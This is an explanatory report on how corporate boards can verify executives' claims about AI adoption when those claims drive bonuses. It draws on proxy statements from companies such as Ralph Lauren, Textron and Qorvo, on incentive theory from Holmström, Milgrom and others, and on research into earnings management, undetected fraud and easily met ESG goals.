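# How boards can verify the AI adoption claims of the executives they pay

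## What are boards asked to believe when they pay for AI adoption?

Some companies now tie part of their executives' pay to how far the company has adopted artificial intelligence (AI). Depending on the company, the measure may be how many employees finished an AI course, how many use the company's AI tools, what share of a task software now does alone, or how many hours of work that saves. The figures come from inside the company, usually from people who report to those executives. The directors, few of whom have worked with the technology, must decide whether to accept the figures and release the money. Verification here means whatever the directors do to satisfy themselves that a figure is correct and reflects the improvement they meant to pay for.

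Shareholders elect the board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and oversees risk, but leaves management (the chief executive and other executives) to run the business. Most of the board's detailed work happens in committees. The compensation committee sets executives' pay and judges at the end of the year whether they met their targets. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the outside auditor and, at some companies, AI. At the clothing company Ralph Lauren, the audit committee oversees AI risk and hears regularly from the Chief Digital and AI Officer, while the Talent Committee scores the AI goals in the bonus plan, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

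American public companies send shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting, where shareholders cast an advisory vote on executive pay ("say on pay"). Nearly everything outsiders know about AI in pay plans comes from these proxy statements.

### How a bonus formula works

Top executives usually receive a salary, an annual cash bonus and a long-term award of shares. For Ralph Lauren's chief executive, Patrice Louvet, the bonus makes up 21% of target pay and shares make up 72%. Companies mostly tie AI goals to the annual bonus.

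At the start of the year, the committee picks a few measures and gives each a weight, which is its share of the total. It also sets three points on each measure. The threshold is the lowest result that earns anything, the target earns the full intended bonus, and the maximum is the point above which a better result earns nothing more. Ralph Lauren's plan for fiscal 2026 shows how the calculation works.

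| Measure | Weight | Threshold (pays 50%) | Target (pays 100%) | Maximum (pays 200%) | Result | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit margin | 40% | 14.0% | 14.6% | 15.3% | 15.5% | 200% |
| Revenue ($ million) | 40% | 7,079.0 | 7,227.7 | 7,589.0 | 7,912.6 | 200% |
| Revenue growth in selected product lines | 10% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 200% |
| Adjusted overhead as a share of revenue | 10% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 46.2% | about 171% |

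Three results beat their maximum. The overhead figure fell between target and maximum, where linear interpolation gives a payout of about 171%. The four weighted payouts add up to 197% of target, which the company's founder received.

For the other top executives, Ralph Lauren also used an AI scorecard as a modifier, which could raise or cut the bonus by up to 10% after the formula had run. The scorecard replaced citizenship and sustainability measures, according to *AI as a Performance Metric*, which Batish and Gordon wrote for the pay-data firm Equilar when Ralph Lauren announced the change. Two of the scorecard's four items were completion rates, one for an AI course for corporate staff and the other for a worldwide security training that includes AI. The other two came from staff surveys, which asked whether employees had received adequate training to use AI tools and how well equipped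 they felt overall.

The Talent Committee found that all four measures, two training rates and two survey results, had exceeded their goals, and it granted the full 10% increase. Because the plan caps bonuses at 200% of target, the increase was worth only three points, or about $121,500 to Louvet. A full 10% cut would have lowered his bonus from $8.1 million to roughly $7.2 million, so about $900,000 of his pay depended on the committee's judgment of those four measures.

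Ralph Lauren published the words "Exceeded Goal" four times, without the goals or the results, so a shareholder cannot tell whether the course beat its goal by one point or by thirty. The company's stated aim was AI literacy and support for staff, which is defensible to reward in a first year, but nothing on the scorecard measures whether anyone works faster, better or at lower cost. The committee judges the financial results only after the outside auditors have issued their opinion on the accounts, but training rates and staff surveys are not part of those accounts.

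Committees also have discretion, the judgment that directors apply to results or payouts. *What Companies Reward*, a study by Hodgson and Jones for the research group The Conference Board, separates it from the metrics. Ralph Lauren's committee may use it only to reduce a bonus. *Proxy Season Signals* (2026), a briefing for members of the National Association of Corporate Directors, includes the cases of a healthcare company whose committee cut payouts although executives had met the formula, and a technology company whose committee capped payouts below the formula's result.

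### How common AI goals are

Pearl Meyer, a consultancy that advises boards on pay, read about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026. By June it had found 58 companies, about 2%, with AI anywhere in their executive incentives. *AI in Incentive Plans*, by Pearl Meyer's Pat Haggerty, reports that 60% of them included AI in a broader goal such as "transformation", 28% considered it when they assessed an individual executive, and 12%, about seven companies, had an explicit AI metric. The firm's later *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (2026) counted 65 companies, 14% of them with an explicit metric.

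Another consultancy, Mercer (2026), found much higher figures. Among 145 S&P 500 companies that filed early in the year, 48% cited AI as a notable accomplishment, 14% had an AI metric in the annual bonus and 2% had one in a long-term plan. Communication services had the highest share of any sector at 33%, while consumer staples, energy and materials had none. With 145 companies spread over eleven sectors, some of the sector percentages must be based on only a few firms.

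Company size explains part of the gap. Pearl Meyer's sample reaches far beyond the largest companies, which use nonfinancial measures of every kind more often. Hodgson and Jones found that S&P 500 firms were 26 percentage points more likely than the broader Russell 3000 to use workforce measures in annual bonuses. But size can't explain the whole gap, because Mercer's 14% is about 20 of 145 companies, while Pearl Meyer found only about seven explicit metrics among 2,500 companies that very probably include most of Mercer's. The two firms must define "metric" differently. Mercer counted any company that named AI or machine learning as a performance metric and left out those that mentioned only "innovation" or "technology". Pearl Meyer probably classes many of the same items as broader goals when they are part of a wider scorecard. On either count, companies rarely give an AI measure its own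 weight, though the largest ones fairly commonly mention AI somewhere in the bonus plan.

Both firms sell pay advice, so both gain when directors think they need a consultant to deal with AI in pay. Neither pushes this view hard, though. Haggerty asks committees to consider first whether their existing financial measures already capture what AI contributes.

AI metrics are becoming more common in executive pay plans, though it is less clear how common they are. The data service proxypro (2026), in *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?*, compared pay plans at 80 of the S&P 100 companies by matching keywords. Sustainability metrics fell by a net ten, and metrics for AI and other new technology rose by a net four. According to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the aerospace and defence company Textron replaced its environmental, social and governance component, which the committee had scored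 at 200% of target for 2025, with an "AI adoption and utilization component" weighted at 5%. The committee will assess the new component qualitatively, Chen (2026) reported for Equilar in *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America*.

Small weights like this are typical. In Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, Noah Kaplan of the pay consultancy FW Cook puts strategic and individual goals at 20% to 30% of a bonus plan, with AI only a portion of that. He thinks most companies use such goals to signal that AI matters. Qorvo, a chip maker, went further and gave the exploration and deployment of AI tools a 20% weight in a long-term share award. Only 59% of votes backed its executive pay in 2025, though shareholders may have had objections unrelated to AI. Its pay committee has since based the fiscal 2027 performance awards on financial measures alone (Boardroom Alpha,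 2026), giving greater transparency as one of its reasons.

Outsiders may soon see less about how companies pay executives for AI adoption. In May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed exempting smaller companies from publishing a discussion of their pay decisions. By NACD's figures, the exemption would cover 81% of the public market. In November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed focusing pay disclosure on the principal executive and financial officers. Pay disclosures could then leave out the executive in charge of AI.

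### Selling AI and using it

A company can earn money from AI by selling it or by using it in its own operations, and pay plans reward both. Among the companies Mercer found with AI metrics, 45% measured both, 35% only internal use and 20% only sales, though all the long-term metrics concerned sales.

Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, based 10% of its executive bonus on winning AI networking business and linked the goal to revenue growth. Salesforce, which sells business software, ties half of a stock-option award to recurring revenue from its AI and data products and the other half to the number of tasks that AI agents complete. (An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks through other programs.) Directors can check revenue against evidence outside the executive's control, because customers sign contracts and pay invoices, and auditors examine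 the accounts. They still have to ask which products count as "AI", since a company can move real revenue into that category by relabeling a product.

Claims about internal AI use are harder to verify because no customer is involved. When management reports that staff now draft contracts with AI, or that software handles most invoices, the evidence comes from the company's own system logs, staff surveys and estimates. Pearl Meyer calls companies that use AI this way "AI-enabled operators" and regards them as an important source of formal AI measures in pay plans.

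### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is a count of activity, such as licences bought, AI agents deployed, staff trained or queries sent. Ralph Lauren's completion rates are counts of this kind, and so, judging by its name, is Textron's utilization component. To accept such a claim, directors need to believe only that the activity was counted correctly, but a correct count doesn't show what the activity was worth. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send 200 AI queries a month each, and found that 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

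An automation rate is the share of a stated set of tasks that a company says software completes without a person. Suppose an insurer reports that AI agents settle 40% of its claims. To accept that figure, the directors must believe that it covers all claims and not just the easy ones, that customers whose claims were counted as settled did not call back the next week, and that no employee corrected the results.

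Productivity claims go a step further and describe AI's effect on people's work, such as hours saved, output per employee or faster handling. Qorvo, for example, had a goal of raising productivity through AI tools. A productivity claim can be wrong even when the count is accurate, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. An executive who reports 50,000 hours saved has subtracted the hours worked from an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken, which nobody observed. Even if the hours were saved, the company doesn't benefit until it does something with them.

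The last category is financial results, such as lower costs, higher margins or new revenue. Auditors and accounting rules cover these figures best, but AI's contribution to them is the hardest to isolate because prices, demand, layoffs and the weather also affect profit. Pearl Meyer warns that if the bonus already rewards profit, a separate payment for AI's contribution may reward the same gain twice.

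A committee that ties pay to financial results instead of activity counts comes closer to what shareholders want, but it is harder to tell whether AI caused those results. Haggerty found that most companies reward adoption, capability building and transformation, and that only a small subset tie pay to revenue or earnings from AI. Pearl Meyer's later analysis offers some hope of progress. At roughly 60% of the companies with AI goals, the projects could reasonably be connected to an identifiable financial or operating result, though the companies may not measure that result today.

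### Who holds the information

Economists describe a board and its executives as principal and agent. The board, as principal, delegates work to executives who know more about that work and may have somewhat different goals. Paying for results is a standard remedy when the board cannot observe the executives' effort. But it works only as well as the board can observe the results, and for AI adoption the executives usually report the results themselves.

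The compensation committee formally chooses the metric, but it often chooses from what management proposes, because management knows which systems can produce a number. Ralph Lauren's committee has an independent pay consultant, Korn Ferry, whose duties include reviewing briefing materials prepared by management and outside advisers. Management retains its own pay consultant. Korn Ferry earned $245,250 for advising the committee in fiscal 2026 and $1,184,376 for other work for the company. The committee examined this and saw no conflict of interest. But Korn Ferry was appointed to advise on pay, and knowing what comparable companies pay for an AI goal does not show whether this company reached it.

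Management also holds the data. Executives' staff run the systems that store usage logs, task records and survey responses, and they write the summary, perhaps a single page, that directors see. Few directors could question that summary without help. The accounting firm EY (2026) found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cite AI experience for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022, but only 5% of all directors are credited with such experience.

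The same imbalance exists for revenue and profit, but accounting rules define those terms and an outside auditor tests the figures. Haggerty sees no clear standard emerging for AI in incentive plans. A company can decide for itself what "adoption" means, and could change that definition next year.

This can happen even when the executive is honest. The chief executive may believe in the programme but depend on others for the figures, and may pass on a total that a department head rounded up or that came from a software supplier's dashboard. The directors would then be relying on someone who had not checked the number either.

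## Why does paying for a number make it less reliable?

A count of AI users can be a fair guide to whether the software helps, as long as nobody has much reason to push it up, because staff keep the tools that save them trouble and drop the rest. Once a bonus depends on the count, an executive can raise it without making the tools more useful, for instance by setting a query quota like the one at the medical-device company. The count is then weaker evidence that the tools help. Economists have modelled when this happens, how much it costs and when a board should pay for the number anyway.

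### The case for using every signal

The theory begins with an argument in favour of paying for such figures. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modelled a principal who cannot see how hard an agent works and sees only a result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The agent dislikes risk. If pay moves with the result, the agent carries some of the luck and wants compensation for it, so the principal has to weigh stronger incentives against a larger pay bill. For a principal who is indifferent to risk, the best contract satisfies

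1 / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here s(x) is the pay for result x, U′ is how much the agent values one more dollar, and λ and μ are fixed numbers, with μ above zero. The term f(x, a) is the probability of result x at effort a, and fₐ is the change in that probability when effort rises slightly. Pay is therefore higher after results that hard work makes more likely than after results it makes less likely.

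Now suppose both sides also observe another signal, y. It is worthless only if

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

which means that someone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. In every other case, a contract that uses y can make both parties better off, however noisy y is. Economists call this the informativeness principle. Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the owner can tell that a part outside the repairman's control failed, the repairman should receive more than if the fault lay in a part under the repairman's care. Researchers have since judged chief executives' pay by whether contracts leave out informative signals, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*.

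Holmström's result gives a reason to include an AI adoption figure in the bonus plan, since profit alone reveals little about how well an executive introduced the software. But the result assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain, that both parties observe it, and that the agent supplies only one kind of effort. An adoption figure comes from the executive's own staff, and an executive can work hard at adoption without making it useful. The theorem also doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, which may be almost nothing.

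### Effort moves towards the paid task

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), described a shift from models "narrowly focused on pay for performance" to models of employees with several tasks. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage when the simpler theory predicts bonuses almost everywhere. They argued that a bonus also directs attention to the tasks it rewards. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may work harder, but they may also take time away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests miss.

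Suppose an executive can spend a day on adoption (buying licences, running courses, chasing teams that have not signed up) or on usefulness (choosing the tasks where AI helps, redesigning the work around it, dropping tools that don't help). The adoption figure rises with each day spent on adoption, and nobody measures usefulness. An extra day on adoption is worth $4,000 to the company, and an extra day on usefulness is worth $10,000. On a fixed salary, the executive spends 20 days a year on each. The board then adds a bonus for adoption, and the executive spends 30 days on it, taking some of the ten extra days from evenings and weekends and the rest from usefulness.

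| Days taken from usefulness | Rise in adoption figure | Gain from adoption | Loss from usefulness | Net effect, before the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | $40,000 | $30,000 | +$10,000 |
| 5 | 50% | $40,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| 8 | 50% | $40,000 | $80,000 | −$40,000 |

The board sees the same 50% rise in every row. Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus, in simplified notation, is

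b = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × K)

where b is the bonus for each day's worth of measured adoption, B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra day on adoption and on usefulness, and d is the number of usefulness days that each extra adoption day displaces. In the denominator, r is the executive's dislike of risk, σ² the random error in the metric, and K how quickly extra adoption work becomes a burden. More error means a smaller bonus.

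If the metric contains no error, the denominator is 1. With d at 0.3, the best bonus is $4,000 − 0.3 × $10,000 = $1,000 a day, a quarter of what the day is worth to the company. At 0.4 the best bonus is zero. Above 0.4 the formula gives a negative bonus, which is pointless in practice because an executive can always lower the number without effort, so the board should pay nothing. Counting adoption more accurately would not help, because the loss occurs in work that the count leaves out.

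Holmström and Milgrom give the extreme case of a contractor remodeling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. If the contractor can shift attention freely between punctuality and these unmeasured qualities, and the job is worthless without them, any bonus for punctuality will draw all the attention away from those qualities. A fixed fee is then best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This assumes the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee.

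An adoption drive can make the usefulness work easier, though, if staff who use the tools discover good uses for them. In that case, d is negative and the formula gives a larger bonus. This seems plausible in the first year of a rollout, but less so once most staff have access. Unlike the contractor, executives also gain something from useful AI, although perhaps years later, because the rest of their bonus usually depends on margin and revenue, as at Ralph Lauren.

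Another option is to divide the work differently. Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the others to someone on flatter pay. A company could do this below the top, with one manager rolling out licences and another redesigning the work, but a chief executive is responsible for both.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

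Two older warnings make a similar point without the algebra. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, and in particular the relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one as soon as it becomes a target, came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is broader and more absolute than what Goodhart wrote.

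Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how governments evaluate social programmes, argued in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. A quota for AI queries makes the query count unreliable, and it also distorts the work itself by using up employees' time.

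Both men described tendencies, and the one Campbell described gets stronger as more depends on the number. Neither law gives a way to estimate how large the damage will be in a particular company, which the multitask formula tries to do.

### Gaming, misreporting and redefinition

Shifting effort is only one way to raise a number. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, also mention exploiting classification rules and timing decisions to catch a temporary reward. A board needs to group these methods slightly differently, by which check would catch each one. For example, an insurer might handle 10,000 claims a year, with software settling 4,000 of them without a person, an automation rate of 40%.

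Metric gaming means raising a number without increasing what it is meant to measure. The executive could have 1,000 of the claims that software settles filed as two smaller claims each. Software would then settle 5,000 of 11,000 claims, about 45%. Every entry in the log would be genuine, so a recount would confirm the figure. Directors would notice the problem only by checking another measure, such as the total cost of handling claims. Ederer and colleagues describe how law schools did much the same to climb the U.S. News rankings, cutting full-time places to lift median test scores and creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

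Misreporting means stating a number that is false under its own definition. The executive reports 46% when the logs still show 4,000 claims out of 10,000, or 40%. A recount from the original records by someone who does not report to the executive would catch this.

Redefinition means changing what the metric counts. Suppose software also drafts 1,500 settlements that an employee then approves. If "settled by software" starts to include them, the rate jumps to 55% with no change in the work. A recount under the new definition would confirm 55%, so the board needs the definition in writing before the year begins. If the definition has to change, the board also needs last year's figure recalculated under the new one. Vague wording lets an executive redefine a metric without changing the written definition, for example by deciding that a two-second approval does not count as human involvement.

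Gaming is harder to prevent when the executive knows the work better than the board. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, only the agent knows which of two tasks is easier, and no openly announced plan that pays in proportion to results can get every agent to work on both. The principal can restore some balance by announcing two possible sets of weights for the tasks and letting chance decide which one applies, because an agent who dislikes risk will work on both. But the agent also expects more pay for the uncertainty, so hiding the weights benefits the principal only under certain conditions.

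### Why a board might tolerate some padding

Economists use the term "costly state falsification" for situations where someone can lie about a result, but only at a cost. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers two people who share a risk, one of whom can falsify an uncertain income. Among contracts that leave no reason to lie, the best ones set the same payment for all low incomes. At higher incomes, the payment changes by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income, which keeps the gain from lying small. However, the best contract overall may involve some lying.

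Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, applied the idea to managers. The manager decides how hard to work, sees the true profit x and reports a figure R. The owner sees only R. Overstating profit by e = R − x costs the manager g(e), which includes the trouble of concealment and the expected penalties. The manager pads the report until one more dollar of padding costs as much as it earns:

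B′(R) = g′(e)

where B is the bonus, so B′(R) is what one more reported dollar adds to it. Crocker and Slemrod assume that the first small exaggeration costs almost nothing. Any bonus that rises with reported profit therefore produces some padding. A flat salary would end the padding, but the manager would then have no reason to work for higher profit, apart from any shares the manager owns.

They worked through an example in which true profit lies between 0 and 1. The last column below follows from their formulas.

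| Manager's share of the company | Effort | Value created, as share of the best possible | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 | 76% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 89% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.62 | 100% | 0 |

With an overstatement of 0.36, a manager without shares whose company earned 0.37 would report about 0.72, nearly twice the true figure. Even so, the bonus secures three-quarters of the best possible value, while a flat salary would secure none because the manager would make no effort. The rows with large shareholdings suit owner-managers better than the heads of big public companies, who may receive most of their pay in shares and still own a tiny part of the firm.

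In this model, a higher report always means a higher true profit, so an owner who knows how costly padding is can work out the true profit from the report. A board looking at "50,000 hours saved" doesn't know this. Padding is probably also cheaper for an AI metric than for profit, because no accounting rules or outside auditor constrain it. If padding a figure by e costs the executive k × e² / 2, the executive pads by the bonus rate divided by k, so halving k doubles the padding. A bonus rate that is tolerable on profit could therefore be far too high on an adoption figure. If checks make padding riskier, the board can offer stronger incentives. Crocker and Slemrod accordingly advise boards not to treat pay and the integrity of reporting as unrelated issues.

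### How much weight a flawed metric deserves

The models mostly support paying for an AI metric, at a weight that fits its quality. Holmström and Milgrom discuss related work by the economist George Baker on measures that respond to effort in the wrong proportions. Such a measure leads people to focus on the tasks that raise it most easily instead of the tasks that are worth most, and the best response is a weaker incentive.

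In a simple example, each unit of effort an executive puts into the claims department adds 3 to the company's value and 1 to the metric. Each unit put into the back office adds 1 to value and 3 to the metric, perhaps because AI agents are easy to switch on there. The cost of effort in each department is half the square of the units spent. If the bonus pays b for each point of the metric, the executive puts b units of effort into claims and 3b into the back office. The company's value rises by 6b and the effort costs 5b², so the net gain is 6b − 5b².

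| Bonus per point (b) | Net gain |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2.25 |

The best rate for the flawed metric is 0.6. For a metric that matched value exactly, the best rate would be 1 and the net gain would be 5. The flawed metric yields a little over a third of that gain at its best rate. Paying half that rate still yields most of the gain available from the flawed metric, but paying double yields none.

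Directors won't know the numbers for this calculation, but they can ask where the metric is easiest to raise and whether AI is worth most in those same places. If there is no overlap, the right weight is zero. It is also zero in the contractor's case, where even a small bonus does harm. Otherwise, a doubtful metric should get a small weight, so Textron's 5% is easier to defend than Qorvo's 20%, unless Qorvo's measure was much better.

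## How often do rewarded executives bend the numbers?

The models predict some padding wherever pay rises with a reported number, but a board also needs to know how much padding happens in practice. The best evidence comes from profit figures, because companies have published them for decades, auditors check them, and regulators sometimes force companies to correct them. Researchers can therefore compare what executives reported with what they stood to gain. AI adoption figures have no such record, and the nearest substitute is the record of the environmental and social goals that AI goals are now replacing in some bonus plans.

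Much of the conduct in these studies is legal. Accountants call it earnings management, which means using accounting choices or the timing of real business decisions to reach a desired profit figure.

### Moving profit between years

A company's profit differs from the cash it took in because accountants make adjustments called accruals, such as recording a sale before the customer pays or spreading the cost of a machine over several years. The rules leave managers some choice about accruals, and their choices mostly move profit from one year to another.

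Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, worked out how a manager would use that choice under a bonus plan with a floor and a cap, like the threshold and maximum at Ralph Lauren. In a year too poor to reach the floor, the manager would push profit down further and save it for next year, which accountants call "taking a bath". Between the floor and the cap, the manager would bring profit forward, and above the cap, the manager would defer it.

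Healy tested this on 94 of the largest American industrial companies, using 1,527 company-years of data from between 1930 and 1980. The most convincing test sorted companies into ten groups by cash flow and, within each group, compared those with a cap in their bonus plan to those without. The capped companies reported lower accruals than the uncapped ones in nine of the ten groups when cash flow had passed the cap, and higher accruals in nine of the ten when it hadn't.

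Healy's evidence that managers held profit back below the floor was weaker, and he saw a reason to distrust it. Accruals are part of profit, so a year with unusually low accruals is more likely to fall below the floor, whatever the manager intended. In 1995 Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan confirmed that managers held profit back at the cap but found no sign of it below the floor, and they attributed Healy's result there to his method. That same year, Gaver, Gaver and Austin found that managers below the floor tended to raise profit. Only Healy's finding at the cap has held up well.

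### Results that land just above the target

If executives had no influence over the last cent of profit, about as many companies would miss a bonus target by a cent as would beat it by a cent. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2017) found that many more just beat it. The 2016 draft of the paper covers 5,810 awards to chief executives at 974 large American companies. In random samples of 50 results, an average of 0.45 more fell just above the target than just below it, an excess of roughly 1% of awards. For goals based on earnings per share, the difference was 0.87, or roughly 2%. The pattern is statistically clear, but the measured excess is small because the test counts only results right beside the target.

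*Compensation Goals and Firm Performance* (Gopalan, 2017), a summary of the published article by one of its four authors, reports that companies clustered just above their earnings-per-share and profit goals but not their sales goals. Executives can probably make up a profit shortfall late in the year more easily than a sales shortfall. The summary also reports no clustering when the goal was to outperform other companies, whose results nobody knows until the period ends. Clustering was stronger when an award depended on one metric, since it is hard to land just above several targets at once.

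The companies that narrowly beat an earnings-per-share target had much higher accruals than those that narrowly missed. Those that narrowly beat a profit target had spent less on research and overheads. Both patterns are consistent with earnings management. But executives may also work harder when a target is within reach, and the researchers could not observe effort. They warn against treating the comparison as proof of cause, since companies choose their own targets.

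Most of the awards did not jump in value when executives reached the target, so the clustering is harder to explain by the bonus alone. The researchers suggest two other motives. Boards set a higher target after a very good year, so executives may prefer to beat the current one only slightly. Chief executives who missed their targets were also more likely to lose their jobs, even after the researchers controlled for actual performance. An AI goal with a 5% weight could create more pressure than its weight suggests if directors treat a miss as a failure of leadership.

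### What finance executives admit

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. One question asked what the executive's company might do, within the accounting rules, if it looked likely near the end of a quarter to miss its earnings target.

| Possible action | Executives who agreed |
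|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like | 80% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small loss of value | 55% |
| Record revenue this quarter, if either quarter is justifiable | 40% |
| Offer customers incentives to buy this quarter | 39% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 28% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | 21% |
| Change accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions | 8% |

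The executives were far more willing to change business decisions than accounting. One interviewee explained that auditors can challenge an accounting policy more readily than an ordinary business decision. The executives were also asked about a project that would return 16% when the company's capital cost 12%. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still match analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make it miss them. Seventy-eight percent said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother from year to year.

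Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part. They answered soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when few would have wanted to admit to creative accounting, so the 8% in the last row may be too low. The executives said that the share price and their own careers mattered more than bonuses. People may be reluctant to name their own bonus as a motive, but the answer fits Bennett and colleagues' finding that results cluster at targets even where pay doesn't jump at the target.

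### Does equity pay make manipulation more likely?

Shares and options make up most of a chief executive's pay at large companies, so they might tempt executives to bend the numbers more than any bonus does. Four well-known studies have conflicting findings on whether they do.

Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting*, studied large American companies that later had to restate their accounts. Misreporting was more likely where the chief executive's options gained more from a rise in the share price. They found no such link for shares, or for salary and bonus. Option holders gain when the share price rises but have limited losses when it falls, so they lose less than shareholders if misreporting is discovered. Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), in *CEO Incentives and Earnings Management*, looked at accruals instead of restatements. Companies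 used accruals more aggressively where the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price, and chief executives cashed in unusually large numbers of options in years when accruals were high.

By contrast, Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006), in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, found no consistent link between equity pay and fraud when they compared companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud with companies it had not. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, paired chief executives in similar circumstances who had different amounts of equity. They did not find that executives with more equity had more irregularities, and some results suggested they had fewer.

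The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Unusual accruals are a statistical estimate, and a fast-growing company can have them for legitimate reasons. Restatements include mistakes as well as deliberate misstatements. SEC cases are more serious, but they are few, and the agency chooses which companies to pursue.

The comparison group matters as much, because companies that hand out a lot of equity tend to differ from others in size, growth and risk, and those differences could produce odd accounting on their own. Armstrong and colleagues' result deserves weight because matching removes the differences that researchers can observe, though it can't remove the ones they can't. Equity can also both encourage and discourage misreporting, since an executive gains from an inflated share price only until the truth comes out. Together, the four studies give a board some reason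 to worry about large option grants, but they don't show that equity pay in general corrupts reporting.

### How much misconduct stays hidden

Studies of restatements and enforcement count only the misconduct that somebody caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much goes undetected.

In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Then its client Enron failed, and suspicion fell on all the others. They had to find new auditors, who had every reason to look hard for old problems, and journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) were looking as well. Nobody had expected this, so executives who had started a fraud earlier could not have planned around it. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and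 if the extra scrutiny exposed all their frauds, then

detection rate = (share of other companies with exposed fraud) / (share of former Andersen clients with exposed fraud)

If fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, people would catch about one fraud in three in normal times.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that 33% of corporate frauds come to light, with a margin of 24% to 45%. Their estimates ranged from 29% for fraud that auditors detected to 52% for SEC accounting cases. Scaling up the known cases, they estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (7% to 14%), and that 41% misstate their accounts in some way beyond clerical error. In the paper's 2014 draft, they estimated that one large company in seven was committing fraud and that only a quarter of frauds came to light.

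The assumption about Andersen's clients has some support. Dyck and colleagues compared them with other companies on eight measures of fraud or likely fraud for 1998 to 2000 and did not find them worse on any. The second assumption, that scrutiny exposed all fraud, is surely too strong, but relaxing it would mean more hidden fraud, so 10% is a cautious estimate in that respect.

The 10% figure is also not the chance that a particular executive has falsified a bonus metric. The companies settled these cases, so no court established intent. "Fraud" here includes failing to disclose another offence, as when the auction house Sotheby's did not tell shareholders that much of its revenue depended on price fixing. The data come from large companies around the turn of the century, when fraud was unusually common, and many of the frauds predate the stricter reporting law Congress passed in 2002.

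About two in three frauds go undetected even in financial accounts, which auditors examine and shareholders' lawyers comb through. So the fact that few executives have been caught inventing AI adoption figures is very weak evidence that executives rarely do.

### Targets that executives almost never miss

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals are the closest precedent for AI goals. Like AI goals, they are mostly part of the annual bonus, carry a small weight and often rely on the company's own data.

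Badawi and Bartlett (2024) read the proxy statements of all S&P 500 companies for the 2023 season in *ESG Overperformance?* They found ESG goals in the executive pay plans of 315 companies, and 247 of them disclosed enough about their annual bonus to show whether executives had met the goals. They then did the same for financial goals in annual bonuses.

| Result reported for the annual bonus | ESG goals (247 companies) | Financial goals (479 companies) |
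|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded every goal | 76% | 44% |
| Missed at least one, but not all | 21% | 33% |
| Missed every goal | 2% | 22% |

Executives exceeded all their ESG goals at 39% of companies and all their financial goals at 42%, so the gap in the totals comes from goals they exactly met. Executives were judged to have exactly met every ESG goal at 67 companies, or 27%, but every financial goal at only five, about 1%. Profit almost never lands exactly on a target, whereas the committee decides what counts as meeting a goal such as "improve our culture".

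Such judgments can be loose. In fiscal 2022, Microsoft's board based 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's bonus on culture, diversity and sustainability, and paid 165% of the target for that part, about $1.24 million. It cited increases of no more than one percentage point in the share of employees from several ethnic groups. The food company Mondelez reported being "at expected progress" on two diversity goals without publishing the targets.

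Executives can earn high scores without bending the numbers. Companies that care about an issue may set goals for it and then meet them. Some goals are easier to hit because executives have far more control over whether a safety course takes place than over next year's demand. A board may also set a modest goal on purpose, to show employees and investors what it considers important.

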